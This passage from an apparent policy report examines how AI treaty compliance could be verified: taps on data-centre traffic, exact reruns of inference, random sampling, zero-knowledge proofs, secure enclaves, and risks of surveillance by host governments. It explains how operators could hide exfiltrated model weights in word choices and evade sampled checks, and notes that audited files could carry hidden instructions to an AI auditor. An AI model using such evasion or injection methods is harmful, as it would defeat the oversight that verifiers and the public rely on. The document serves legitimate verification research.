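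Accepting small mismatches gives the operator room to hide a message in the choice of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls the servers and smuggles out a model's weights in this way. The paper's method severely limits the attacker by rerunning the model with the same random choices and tolerating only small deviations.

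What remains is still a lot at the scale of a large data centre. One of the models they tested has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so a freely chosen token can carry about 17 bits. Cankaya and colleagues take from the results that less than 0.5% of this stays available to the attacker, or about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the total is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

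At that speed, an attacker would extract a terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the data centre is fully busy and the attacker controls every answer, but the rate is far higher than the operator could achieve through faked failures. Approximate reruns might also lead independent computers inside the enclosure to reach different verdicts on the same record.

Cankaya therefore tested whether exact reruns are possible without slowing the operator's machines (*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, 2026). He used two widely used programs for running language models, unmodified, on rented Nvidia GPUs. He repeatedly gave them the same prompts, typically about 10,000 tokens long, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words.

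The results were identical to the last bit when he held constant the number format and the conditions that his draft would have operators record. One of those conditions is the batch size, the number of requests that a GPU processes together. Two A100 GPUs rented from different companies gave the same results. The content of the other requests in a batch never affected the outcome, although their number often did. Switching between an older and a newer version of Nvidia's software changed the model's internal values by 1–5%.

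Some models in compressed number formats did give different results between runs. Cankaya traced this to code that lets parts of the GPU add their numbers in whatever order they finish. A compressed version of Qwen3 8B gave repeatable results with one piece of software and varying results with another. An operator can therefore often avoid the problem by choosing its software carefully.

Exact reruns would be inconvenient if the verifier needed every type of GPU that an operator might use. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the GPUs' rounding on ordinary processors, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small model. The program matched every value from four types of Nvidia GPU for the feed-forward block, one of the two main parts of each layer. For the attention block, the other main part, it matched all 71 million values in a test with 4,000 tokens. Cankaya also checked a complete pass through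 the model.

This is strong evidence for the setups he tested, but those setups do not yet cover what a large AI company runs. The imitation works only for Nvidia GPUs, and it does not work for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. Most leading models are mixture-of-experts models. Several models of this type did give identical results when he reran them on real GPUs, and he expects to be able to extend the program to them.

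Rounding can also expose undeclared work. An operator might add requests to a batch without recording them, but the larger batch can change the rounding in the declared answers. This clue is sometimes missing. With prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, batch size made no difference while the model processed the prompt, and some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results while it generated the answer. Some software now gives the same results for every batch size. This makes reruns simpler but removes the clue, so negotiators might have to decide which kind of software operators may use.

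### Measuring what a rerun cannot explain

If exact reruns are impossible, the verifier can still measure how much information could be hidden in the mismatches. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a system based on this measurement. All traffic passes through a device called a verifier interlock, which commits to it in encrypted form. The verifier then picks outputs at random, and the operator must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts them well.

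The better the rerun predicts the output, the less information the operator could have hidden in it. If the rerun gives a token a probability of 50%, the operator's choice of that token could carry one bit. At 99% it could carry only about 0.014 bits, and at 100%, none. A treaty could limit the total unexplained information, much as a warhead attribute sets a limit on mass. Not every rounding error would then count as a violation, but governments would have to agree on the limit.

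The paper suggests three ways to do the recomputation without exposing the operator's secrets:

- The operator recomputes the output inside an enclosure that the verifier controls.
- The verifier recomputes it inside an enclosure that the operator controls.
- The operator supplies a zero-knowledge proof.

The verifier can make sure that nobody feeds in a ready-made answer from outside if the operator's computers are in the verifier's enclosure. If the verifier's computers are in the operator's enclosure instead, the verifier has more reason to believe the result, but its machines handle the operator's secrets and only the operator's enclosure stops those secrets from leaking. Nuclear inspections faced a similar choice over which side supplied the detectors. Cankaya's enclosure is a compromise in which computers from both sides handle the secrets and neither side's machine can release a result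 alone.

Like Cankaya's draft, the paper describes a design, and it only sketches a plan for a prototype.

### How many records to check

The verifier cannot rerun everything, because that would take about as much computing as the original work. A random sample is enough to detect violations that are common. If a share p of the records break the rules and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is

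P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is Baker's formula for the number of chips to inspect, rearranged. If a fraction p of the records are violations, each check has a 1 − p chance of finding nothing wrong, and the chance that all n checks find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If 1% of the records are violations, the chance that 300 checks find nothing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 clean checks, the verifier can therefore be 95% confident that violations make up no more than about 1% of the records.

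The result hardly depends on the size of the data centre. Three hundred checks are as informative for ten million records as for a hundred thousand, so the relative cost of monitoring falls as sites grow. But the same 300 checks are almost useless against rare violations:

| Checks | Violations in 1 record per 100 | 1 per 1,000 | 1 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
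| 30,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

If one in 10,000 requests breaks a rule at a site that handles a million requests a day, there are 100 violations a day. A verifier who checks 300 requests at random each day would have a 3% chance of catching at least one violation on a given day. If the operator continued at the same rate, that chance would be about 59% over 30 days and 95% over 100 days. This may deter a government that wants to break a rule for years. However, the same checks would have only a 0.03% chance of catching a single request for help with a weapon. Random checks are therefore better suited to rules about a data centre's main activity than to rules about individual uses.

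The formula assumes every sample is random. The operator must commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will choose, and must have no way to predict or influence the choice. The sample must also be drawn from all the traffic, because extra checks cannot find a message that bypassed the tap.

The other assumption is that a check always recognises a violation. This is reasonable for an exact rerun of a declared model, but much less so for a program that has to judge what a user intended. If the check catches only half the violations it examines, 300 checks at a violation rate of 1% have a 78% chance of catching at least one, instead of 95%, and the verifier needs about 600 checks to get back to 95%. False alarms add up here too. If one check in a thousand fails for an innocent reason, a site with 300 checks a day will have at least one false alarm on about 26% of days.

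Cankaya's estimates suggest that the computing itself would need relatively few processors. He assumes a model that uses 100 billion of its parameters for each token. Rerunning 3,200 requests a day, each of 6,000 tokens, would occupy about three large server processors. If they also had to imitate the GPUs' rounding, he thinks it would take at least ten times as many, or about 30. His pessimistic case, with 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens, needs 275 processors, or about 2,750 if they imitate the rounding. That is more than the "tens to hundreds" in his summary, but still few compared with the GPUs in a data centre that has 100,000 of them.

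### What remains to be built

Training is harder to capture than serving. A few hundred chips can serve a model on their own, so one tapped link can carry everything that enters and leaves the group. A large training run may use a whole data centre, and its chips exchange huge amounts of data throughout. The verifier would have to put the boundary around the entire cluster or tap the much faster links inside it. Cankaya expects taps on those links could record only random samples of the traffic. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is studying whether passive splitters work at such speeds under realistic conditions.

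Exact reruns are also less certain for training, which Cankaya did not test. Training software uses more code that adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Repeatable alternatives exist, and some leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable, but nobody has used them to show that training can be exactly rerun, as Cankaya did for serving. A compute cap is the easiest rule to write as a number, but it applies to training and so depends on the least developed part of the system.

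Nobody has built the whole system. In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues released their design for the traffic device with a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. A single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues expect specialised hardware to close the gap. In 2020, other researchers built an active warden for 100-gigabit links from a programmable network switch, but a treaty would probably need one with fixed circuits, which does not exist yet.

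Many of the other parts are already in commercial use. The German stock exchange, for example, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its trading network in Frankfurt. This shows that large organisations can record fast networks reliably, but the exchange was monitoring its own equipment and did not have to convince a hostile government.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small demonstration would cost about as much as a few engineers for a few months. For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, they estimate that the hard drives to store a year of plain records would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, less than 1% of the cost of such a site. They call the figure pessimistic because it assumes that every token travels in its own wrapper of about 200 bytes.

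Cankaya's target is for the complete system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. His calculation for the taps holds only if total traffic is no more than about 100 times what users' requests and the model's answers would produce at full capacity. He lists the actual mix of traffic as an open question.

The largest gap is physical security. The design assumes that every cable is tapped, that nobody tampers with the taps and that nobody removes a hard drive. Cankaya proposes that cameras, sensors or guards watch the equipment continuously, record who enters and what they touch, and monitor the cables and the outer perimeter. Radio and sound sensors would send the verifier only an alarm. Because the other side might bribe or threaten a guard, he suggests teams of people from different backgrounds who also watch each other.

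These are heavy demands on a commercial site. Even short visits to a single facility caused friction in the British exercise of 2010. A data centre would need guards that both sides accept for years, and technicians would have to enter regularly to replace broken machines. Cankaya leaves out how the parties would install the equipment securely, and asks how to power the enclosure when a power cable can carry a signal. A government could also build a copy of the system and practise attacking it in secret, then attack the real one only once it had a method that worked.

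## Using cryptographic proofs or secure chips instead

An operator could also give the verifier a yes-or-no answer without an evaluation enclosure. It could compute the answer on its own machines and supply a zero-knowledge proof that the answer is correct. Or it could use a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that hides the data and signs the result. With a proof, the verifier relies on mathematics, but producing the proof takes a great deal of extra computing. An enclave is much faster, but the verifier has to trust a chip on someone else's premises.

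### What the operator commits to and proves

In the example of the user who asked a model to summarise a contract, the operator has already committed to the model's weights, and the tap has committed to the request and the summary. The operator now proves that the committed model, given the committed request, produces the committed summary. The verifier checks the proof against the commitments and checks whether the model is on the approved list, without seeing the weights, the contract or the summary.

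Checking is quick because random tests can replace most of the arithmetic. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose table A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), table B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the operator claims that their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2. It multiplies B by them to get (17, 23), then multiplies A by (17, 23) to get (63, 143). Multiplying C by 1 and 2 also gives (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the operator had written 23 instead of 22, C would have given 65 instead of 63. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, this test needs about 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that most large-model systems use a related test, called sumcheck, on numbers that stay hidden behind commitments.

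Such tests need exact arithmetic, but GPUs round their results. Most systems therefore convert the model's numbers to whole numbers first, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the operator's GPUs usually do. The converted model might choose a different word from the one in the recorded summary, unless the operator also serves its users with the converted model.

The proof hides the weights, but in many schemes the verifier has to know the model's architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its layers. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) also warns that proofs of training do not hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because that procedure is written into the proof or the program that checks it.

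### How long proofs take

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. According to *DiFR* (2025), committing to the weights took another 986 seconds, though an operator can reuse that commitment. Generating text normally takes a new pass for every token, so *DiFR* estimates that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days. Newer systems avoid most of that time by proving the whole answer at once.

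Xia and colleagues list zkLLM's successors, including zkAgent, DeepProve, VeriLoRA and a system from the company Attestable. They warn that the systems' figures are not directly comparable because the systems use different hardware, number formats and security levels.

| System | Model | Hardware | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 0.39 seconds per token |
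| zkAgent (2026) | GPT-2 | Server processor | About 0.30 seconds per token |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Server processor | Up to 86 tokens a minute |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | One H100 | 53 tokens a second |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | 3 to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning only | One A100 | 122–249 seconds per training step |

Attestable's figure is about twenty times better than zkLLM's, on a model more than twice the size, but the company published it in a blog post without peer review. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) handles the largest model in these sources, with 70 billion parameters, by proving only a sample of its layers, and the result comes from a single run.

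Speeds also vary a good deal between laboratories. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds with a 7-billion-parameter model. Xia and colleagues timed one layer of a model that size on a revised version of the software, and their result implies about 25 minutes for the whole model. The first paper's lightweight method is far quicker, with commitments that take milliseconds. However, it rests on weaker assumptions, and its proofs contain some of the model's weights and internal values, which makes it a poor choice for an operator whose main worry is theft.

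Random sampling makes even slow proofs practical. Cankaya's typical case for the enclosure was 3,200 requests a day of 6,000 tokens each, or 19.2 million tokens. At Attestable's speed, one H100 could prove about 4.6 million tokens a day, so four or five would be enough. At zkLLM's speed, the same work would take about 87 A100s. Cankaya assumed a larger model, so the real GPU counts would be higher, but still small for a site with 100,000 GPUs.

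### Proving a training run

A compute cap applies to training, which is harder to prove because a run may contain a hundred thousand steps, each changing every weight. The RAND paper on verifying AI agreements put the cost of proving it at roughly 500,000 times that of the training itself. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a method that they expect to add only about 2–10%. It works as follows:

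1. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a specification of the training procedure, including the architecture.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer proves that it carried out one training step on them correctly.
3. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. The auditor's taps hash the traffic between machines.
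4. Once the developer can no longer change the hashes, the auditor picks steps and results at random. The developer reruns those steps and proves that the results are correct.
5. Each proof includes a running total of operations and shows that it is still below the declared limit.

The last step gives the yes-or-no answer that a compute cap requires. The specification also stays private because the auditor sees only its hash. The number of layers and the model's approximate size would still be apparent, however.

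Most of the saving comes from sampling. For each set of results it examines, the auditor checks 4,605 randomly chosen values, which is enough to almost always detect errors if 1% of the values are wrong. The proposal therefore gives weaker assurance than the full proof behind the RAND estimate. If an auditor examines 1,000 steps from a run of 100,000, a developer who cheats in 1% of the steps has about a 0.004% chance of escaping detection, while one who cheats in a single step has a 99% chance. Missing a few steps matters little for a compute cap, since exceeding the cap by much takes many extra steps, but it could matter for a rule against training on particular data.

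The estimates assume a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, and a training budget of $100 million. Proving one full training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. The paper's example audit includes ten such proofs and thousands of smaller ones, for about $326,000. Most of the overall cost comes from making training repeatable, so that reruns match exactly. This slowed training by 1.6–8.2% in tests on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues did not measure how the other parts of the total affect a whole training step.

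They think a deployable proof of concept is possible within about 36 months, or by mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for purpose-built chips. They also list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of how to adjust the weights, for a full language model in the GPUs' own arithmetic. Their first target is a model with only a million parameters, and they accept that failure would mean redesigning the protocol. Another problem is matching the bytes on a cable to the numbers in the training run, because the layout of the bytes depends on software settings. The auditor would also have to distinguish cheating from the 100 to 1,000 random hardware errors expected in a run of this size.

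The design covers only the first main phase of training, at a single site. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, so it leaves out most of today's leading models. The 36-month estimate therefore looks optimistic for a treaty that applied to all of them.

Proving something about the finished model is much faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs in 41–59 seconds for models with just over a billion parameters, and anyone can check them in under half a second. The proofs certify that the model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor, but they don't show how much computing went into the model, so they could not be used to enforce a compute cap.

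### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the computation in its statement. An operator could prove every step of a declared training run while training a second model on other chips, or prepare commitments for a run that never took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include network taps for this reason. Proofs could therefore replace the evaluation enclosure, but not the equipment that records the traffic.

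The statement can also be weaker than it sounds. Xia and colleagues describe research in which a provider keeps a large model's architecture but chooses weights that reduce it to a much smaller model. The proof remains valid because the provider did run the model it committed to. This trick is less useful if the authorities had already examined that model.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no general zero-knowledge method exists for checks that depend on an outside source, such as a doctor's judgement of confidential medical records. This holds even if the verifier can spend far longer on the check than the original computation took. An employer that had to question the doctor itself to be sure of the answer would need to know what was in the records. Under a treaty, an operator could prove that an agreed screening program had labelled a conversation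 harmless, but it could not, in general, prove privately that a panel of experts would agree.

Privacy becomes possible again if the outside source signs each answer. The doctor reads the records and signs a judgement, and the operator proves that it holds a valid signature. But then everyone has to trust the signer, who also sees the secrets. Chiesa and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware could sign the answers when the source is a program or a database.

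### Secure enclaves and attestation

*AI Identity* (2026) describes an enclave as a hardware-isolated area that protects both the program and its data while it runs. The owner of a computer normally controls everything on it, but the enclave should keep its contents hidden even from the owner. Through remote attestation, an outsider can check which program is inside:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and publishes the information needed to check its signatures.
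2. When the operator loads a program, the chip computes a hash of it.
3. The program creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and keeps the private key inside the enclave.
4. The chip signs a report containing the program's hash and the new public key.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the agreed program.
6. The verifier uses the public key to open an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

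CIVET's inspectors did something similar when they supplied check data for every word of its program. In a data centre, a program running in an enclave could read the operator's records, test them against the treaty and return a signed pass or fail. Enclaves are already on sale and run programs at close to normal speed. Xia and colleagues cite a system that commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning and reruns a sample of the work in trusted hardware. It added 11–36% overhead to training.

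The main weakness of secure chips is that someone with physical access can attack them. Manufacturers designed them mostly for cloud computing, where customers worry about hostile software or a curious administrator, and generally don't promise protection against an attacker who tampers with the hardware. A host government can enter the building or order the operator to let its engineers in. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several attacks that used physical access to the machine to defeat current commercial enclaves.

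If the enclave were broken, the host government could read the operator's secrets. If the government could also forge the chip's signature, it could send the verifier a false pass. An ordinary attestation does not show where the chip is. Engineers have proposed tying the attestation to a particular data centre, but the verifier would then have to trust the company that runs the building.

The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer. Only a few companies make suitable chips, and the best known, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are American. A Chinese verifier checking the US government would rely on firms under that government's authority.

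### A chip built for verification

A proposed chip called FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would avoid some of these problems. James Petrie and Onni Aarne set out the technical options in a 2025 report for ARIA, a British government research agency. A guarantee processor would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case, monitor the chip's work and enforce agreed rules. It could count the operations in a training run and sign a statement that the total was below the cap. It could also stop the run at the cap, whereas the nuclear barriers could only report a result.

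The design would be open, so both sides could study it. Because there would be thousands of identical processors, inspectors could also take apart a random sample, as in the Los Alamos procedure. But the host would have the processors for years, far longer than it would have a warhead detector.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that purpose-built chips would take six to ten years, and they expect an open design to take even longer because governments would have to agree on it first. The delay is plausible, although they are promoting a rival method. Governments would also need another solution for the 20 million leading AI chips that already exist, unless engineers found a way to add the processors to those chips.

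### An AI auditor with four answers

Enclaves could also help with questions that are hard to write as exact rules. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) puts the file-reading auditor mentioned earlier inside an enclave, where a simple filter allows only four replies to the verifier: "true", "false", "unsure" and "error".

The organisation first gives the auditor a hash of every file, and the audit stops if a file later doesn't match its hash. The auditor can search the files and open any of them. The auditor records its reasoning in a log that only the organisation can decrypt, and both parties sign a hash of their exchange.

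Even if each question has only four possible answers, the verifier can learn a secret by asking enough questions, such as whether the first digit of a password is a 1. Each answer reveals at most two bits, so a limit of 40 questions per session caps the leakage at 80 bits. That is much too little to copy a model, but a 256-bit encryption key could leak in four sessions, so the organisation also has to limit the number of sessions.

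Rowstron tested the system on the public code of 21 computer science papers. The first two questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether there was good evidence that it had produced the results. The answers should mostly have been yes, and 37 of the 42 were. He read the other five, and they appeared to be fair criticisms. He then gave the verifier a randomly chosen wrong paper for each set of code, and all 42 answers were no. An earlier draft of his own paper also failed, because it described a limit on questions that the program did not yet have.

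The answers were less consistent on three further questions that called for judgement, such as whether the code seemed complete. These questions had little to do with the paper, yet 18 of the 63 answers changed when Rowstron swapped the papers and kept the code the same. He found that these were mostly borderline cases. A treaty would have borderline cases too, and a government accused of a violation would want the same evidence to produce the same verdict each time.

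The tests did not show that the system keeps secrets. Rowstron used an ordinary computer that imitated an enclave, and the auditor sent what it read to Google's Gemini 3 Pro over the internet. A smaller model could run entirely inside the enclave, but he expects it to be less capable. If used in a treaty, the system would also be as physically vulnerable as any other enclave.

The audited organisation could also hide instructions to the auditor in its own files. Rowstron accepts that he cannot fully prevent this and relies on the signed record as evidence afterwards. This record may deter a company that a court can order to decrypt its log, but it is less likely to deter a government, which can refuse.

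### Comparing the methods

The costs in this table come from different assumptions, so they show only rough differences.

| Method | Who or what both sides must trust | What the verifier learns if it works | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof system, the checking program and the taps | The verdict, commitments and often the architecture | A few to dozens of GPUs for sampled answers; an estimated 2–10% for training | Working software for answers; no complete proof of large-scale training |
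| Commercial enclave | The manufacturer, and everyone with physical access | The verdict and which program ran | Low for serving; 11–36% in one fine-tuning system | On sale, but not secure against a host government |
| FlexHEG | The shared design, the factories and the case | The verdict | Unknown | Probably more than six to ten years away |
| Evaluation enclosure | The guards and the physical barrier; each side trusts its own computer | The verdict and the hashes of challenged records | From about three to 2,750 server processors, plus security | A design with some parts tested |

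Cankaya treats the enclosure as his tentative first choice and proofs as an alternative if they mature. This is sensible for now, because the enclosure can run any program the parties agree on, including ones that nobody can yet turn into a practical proof. But the operator produces proofs on its own machines, so the weights and messages do not have to go anywhere new, and the host government gains no extra place to look for them. This advantage matters more at a data centre than in a warhead inspection.

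Cryptographic proofs may become practical quite soon for checking that a site used an approved model, especially if operators serve models in whole-number formats. Commercial enclaves are too weak to be the only protection, but they could further protect the enclosure's own computers, where guards from both sides would make tampering harder.

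## Keeping the host government from using the monitoring system

The warhead barriers never had to keep anything from the host, which already knew what was in its own warheads. Cankaya's design for data centres inherits part of this assumption, because his threat model treats a government and all its companies as one party that may be trying to cheat. This makes sense for catching violations, since a government could easily fool a verifier who relied on its companies to expose it. But it also means that a customer's messages can pass from the operator to the government without crossing any boundary the design defends. Cankaya wants the system to be secure against the data centre's owner and the verifier, but a host government that wants to read its own citizens' messages is usually neither of these.

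Scher lists political repression and surveillance overreach among the ways bad actors could misuse verification mechanisms. How much a monitoring system would help them depends on what they could do without it. A government that can already order a company to copy a customer's messages gains little from another place to copy them. It gains much more if the treaty makes companies keep messages they would otherwise have deleted, or sort messages so that one person's are easy to find.

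### Five points of access

The operator's store of plain records is the most valuable target. Cankaya's rule that no confidential data may leave the site, even in encrypted form, keeps all of them on the host's territory. An official with access could read months of users' questions, uploaded documents and the answers they received. Without the treaty, much of this data might not be kept. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the RAND paper, notes that some prominent AI companies let customers choose "zero data retention", and that the practical reasons for storing training data may apply less strongly to what users type. A treaty that required a year of records would remove that choice at every monitored site.

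Misuse of the store would be hard to detect. Copying a file does not change it, so the operator could still answer every challenge from the verifier. Cameras might catch an official carrying a hard drive out of the building, but not an employee sending the files to a ministry under a secret order. The first sign of misuse might be a prosecutor quoting a private conversation in court.

The host could get a live copy of the traffic at the network taps, instead of an archive. The tap receives all the traffic before reducing it to hashes, so a recorder in its place would capture everything. Cankaya cites lawful interception as an established use of network taps. One American product, Subsentio's Safe Harbor Probe, connects through taps or copying ports on network switches. Roughly 100 service providers that must comply with CALEA, the 1994 law that requires telecommunications companies to be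 able to carry out authorised wiretaps, use it.

A government with such powers may not need a treaty to get a feed from a data centre. But the treaty would make it easier, because every monitored link would have a tapping point inside the site, where the traffic may be readable. According to the RAND paper, taps on the links between chips are useful only if operators leave that traffic unencrypted or share the key, and either would help an eavesdropper as well as a verifier. An added recorder would be fairly easy to notice, because the verifier watches the cabling and another splitter would weaken the light. But the host could take its feed from the operator's own copy of the traffic, without touching anything the verifier watches.

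The record labels would make the archive easy to search. Cankaya describes a private manifest, detailed enough to include individual tokens, and an optional public one for the verifier. The public one might show only that one range of hashes is the answer to a prompt and the next is a file download. The host could often find out who used a service and when from operators' existing billing logs, but these differ between companies and may contain mistakes. The enclosure checks the manifest against the traffic, so the host would get an index in a standard format that a foreign government had helped to verify. Outsiders would not notice if officials copied it, but they would be more likely to notice a demand for extra details, such as account names, if the parties had published the agreed format.

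The screening software inside the enclosure could be changed to look for different things without new hardware. Cankaya wants this flexibility because the rules will change, and he argues that records of every pass through a model would in principle allow screening for any governance objective. A program written to find people who want to make nerve agents could be changed to find people who want to organise a strike. The host might be able to do this without the monitor, by ordering an operator to change the misuse filters it already runs. However, the enclosure would let the host search old records as well as new ones, at every site, with the same program. Because the enclosure normally examines a random sample, it would be a poor way to find one person but a good way to estimate how many people were discussing the strike.

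*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) suggests that a single verification system could show compliance with corporate standards, domestic law and international agreements, which would reduce companies' costs. Including domestic law may also be the easiest way for political questions to enter the system. The host could pass a law against "extremist" speech and ask the parties to add it to the software's checks, without having to break into anything. The verifier would know about the new question, since its own computer in the enclosure has to run the same program. Whether it objected would depend on how much it cared about the host's citizens and what the host offered in return.

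Finally, the host could use the results if they identified an operator or a customer. In Cankaya's design, a fail can include the hashes of suspicious records. The hashes don't reveal the records on their own, but anyone who has the plain records can quickly find the matching ones, so a warning about the site also points to a person. Scher mentions the user's organisation, along with power draw and memory use, among the features that software could use to classify what chips are doing. A report broken down by organisation would show the host which companies and groups were doing what kind of computing. The host could compile something similar from billing records, one company at a time. The verifier could easily see that a report contained customers' names, but not what the host did with them.

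### Interception systems in the wrong hands

Telephone networks provide some precedents. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders listened to the mobile phones of about 100 people on Vodafone's network in Greece, including the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis. They had planted software in the company's exchanges that activated functions meant for lawful interception. Vodafone was not using these functions, which had arrived with a software upgrade. In the Salt Typhoon case, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA announced in November 2024 that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies. They had also copied some of the information that law enforcement agencies had requested under court orders.

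The Greek and American cases show that someone other than the authorised user can exploit access built for that user, and that this can go on for months before anyone notices. Neither case shows a host government misusing a system under its own authority, because the Greek government was among the victims and the intruders in the United States were foreign. The Greek case also suggests that switching a function off is a weak safeguard. If the taps at a data centre are not supposed to search or store traffic, their makers should leave out the circuits that would let them.

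### Keeping fewer records

Deleting records early is the simplest protection. The RAND paper suggests keeping users' data for perhaps a few days, especially if the checks find nothing wrong. For comparison, Cankaya mentions a 2021 American rule that required federal civilian agencies at the highest of four logging levels to keep complete copies of their network traffic for 72 hours. The government replaced this rule in May 2026. His own team's cost estimate for AI data centres assumed a full year of retention.

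The operator could also keep only a small sample of its records. In one variant from the RAND paper, the verifier chooses records at random from a list of hashes, without seeing their contents, and the operator stores those and deletes the rest. As with other random checks, the operator would have to commit to the whole batch before the verifier chose.

Suppose a site handles a million requests a day and the operator keeps only the 3,200 that the verifier chooses, or 0.32%. If one request in 1,000 breaks the rules, the sampling formula used earlier gives about a 96% chance that the sample includes at least one violation. The chance would be the same if the operator kept every request and the verifier chose 3,200 later, so keeping only the sample does not weaken routine checks.

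The verifier does lose the ability to go back to old records. If a whistleblower reports in September that the site ran an unapproved model for an hour in March, the verifier will have the hashes from that hour but few, if any, of the records. It also cannot re-examine old records with better software, which was one reason for keeping them. The loss is greatest for rare violations and for kinds of cheating that nobody yet knows how to recognise.

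Cankaya would also let operators regenerate records instead of storing them. Recreating the exact network packets is difficult because ordinary operating systems divide data into packets differently each time, but he reports that forthcoming research demonstrates networking software that avoids this. Regeneration saves disk space but adds little privacy, because the operator cannot regenerate what a user typed and must keep the request. Anyone who has the request and the model can recreate the answer.

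Two other options in the RAND paper depend on the customer. Large organisations could keep their own records and submit them on request, which would help a foreign company whose offices are outside the host's territory. Customers with little data could be exempt, and would only confirm that their use complied with the rules. The verifier would still have to check the identities of a sample of these customers, to make sure that one large user was not posing as thousands of small ones. That makes the exemption less useful to a small political group, which would want to avoid an identity check. Small customers might also fail to notice that they were getting a somewhat smaller model than the operator had declared.

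### Splitting the key

The operator could lock the remaining records so that nobody could open them without the verifier's help. Similarly, CIVET's host could not use the stored template without the inspecting side's memory card.

Suppose, for example, that the key to a record is 1101. The operator's equipment picks random digits, say 0110, as the operator's share. It then makes the verifier's share, 1011, by writing a 1 wherever the key and the operator's share differ and a 0 wherever they match. Comparing the two shares in the same way gives 1101 again. Someone who has only 0110 has learned nothing about the key, because all 16 possible keys could still be right. A real key would have at least 128 digits. The operator would use a new key for each record, encrypt the verifier's share so that only the verifier could read it, and erase the original key.

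When the verifier challenged a record, the enclosure would combine the two key shares, decrypt the record and check it against its hash. The check would be as strong as before. If the host seized the operator's disks, it would have only encrypted files and one share of each key.

Under this arrangement, a verifier that lost or withheld its shares could prevent an honest operator from proving its innocence, so the parties would have to agree on who was to blame when a record could not be opened. Giving a share to a neutral third party as a backup would reduce the risk. Citizens might also dislike a foreign government holding half the key to their messages, even though that half would be useless without the other.

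The larger weakness is that the data are readable until the operator encrypts them. A host government that can order the operator to copy new messages as they arrive does not need the key. Splitting the key therefore protects people from a government that becomes interested in them after their messages are encrypted, but not from one that is already having new messages copied.

### Limiting what the equipment can do

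Taps with fixed circuits are the least controversial safeguard because the verifier wants them too. Neither government could turn such a tap into a search tool by sending it new software. The drawback is that technicians would have to replace the tap to fix a fault or support a new network format, since a software update could do neither.

Cankaya's basic version does not need the labels, since the verifier can challenge a range of hashes. But the tap cuts the traffic at arbitrary points, so the range has to be wide enough to contain complete files. Leaving out the labels therefore keeps the host from having an index, but it brings more people's messages into the enclosure at each check. A reasonable compromise would be to label the type of object, such as a prompt or a file transfer, and never the customer.

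The hardest choice is between screening software that the parties can reprogram and a closed, published list of questions. Suppose the list has three questions: whether the declared model produced the recorded answers, whether that model is approved, and whether any training run exceeded the compute cap. Anyone could see that none is about politics, and an operator that received a different question would know that someone was misusing the system.

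But a fixed list of tests has drawbacks for the verifier. The RAND paper notes that writing tests entirely in advance can take foresight that is hard to achieve. An AI auditor could adapt its tests to what it finds, but then nobody could publish every question beforehand. Harack also points out that some tests have to be secret, either to stop operators from preparing for them or because the tests themselves contain dangerous information, as a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may.

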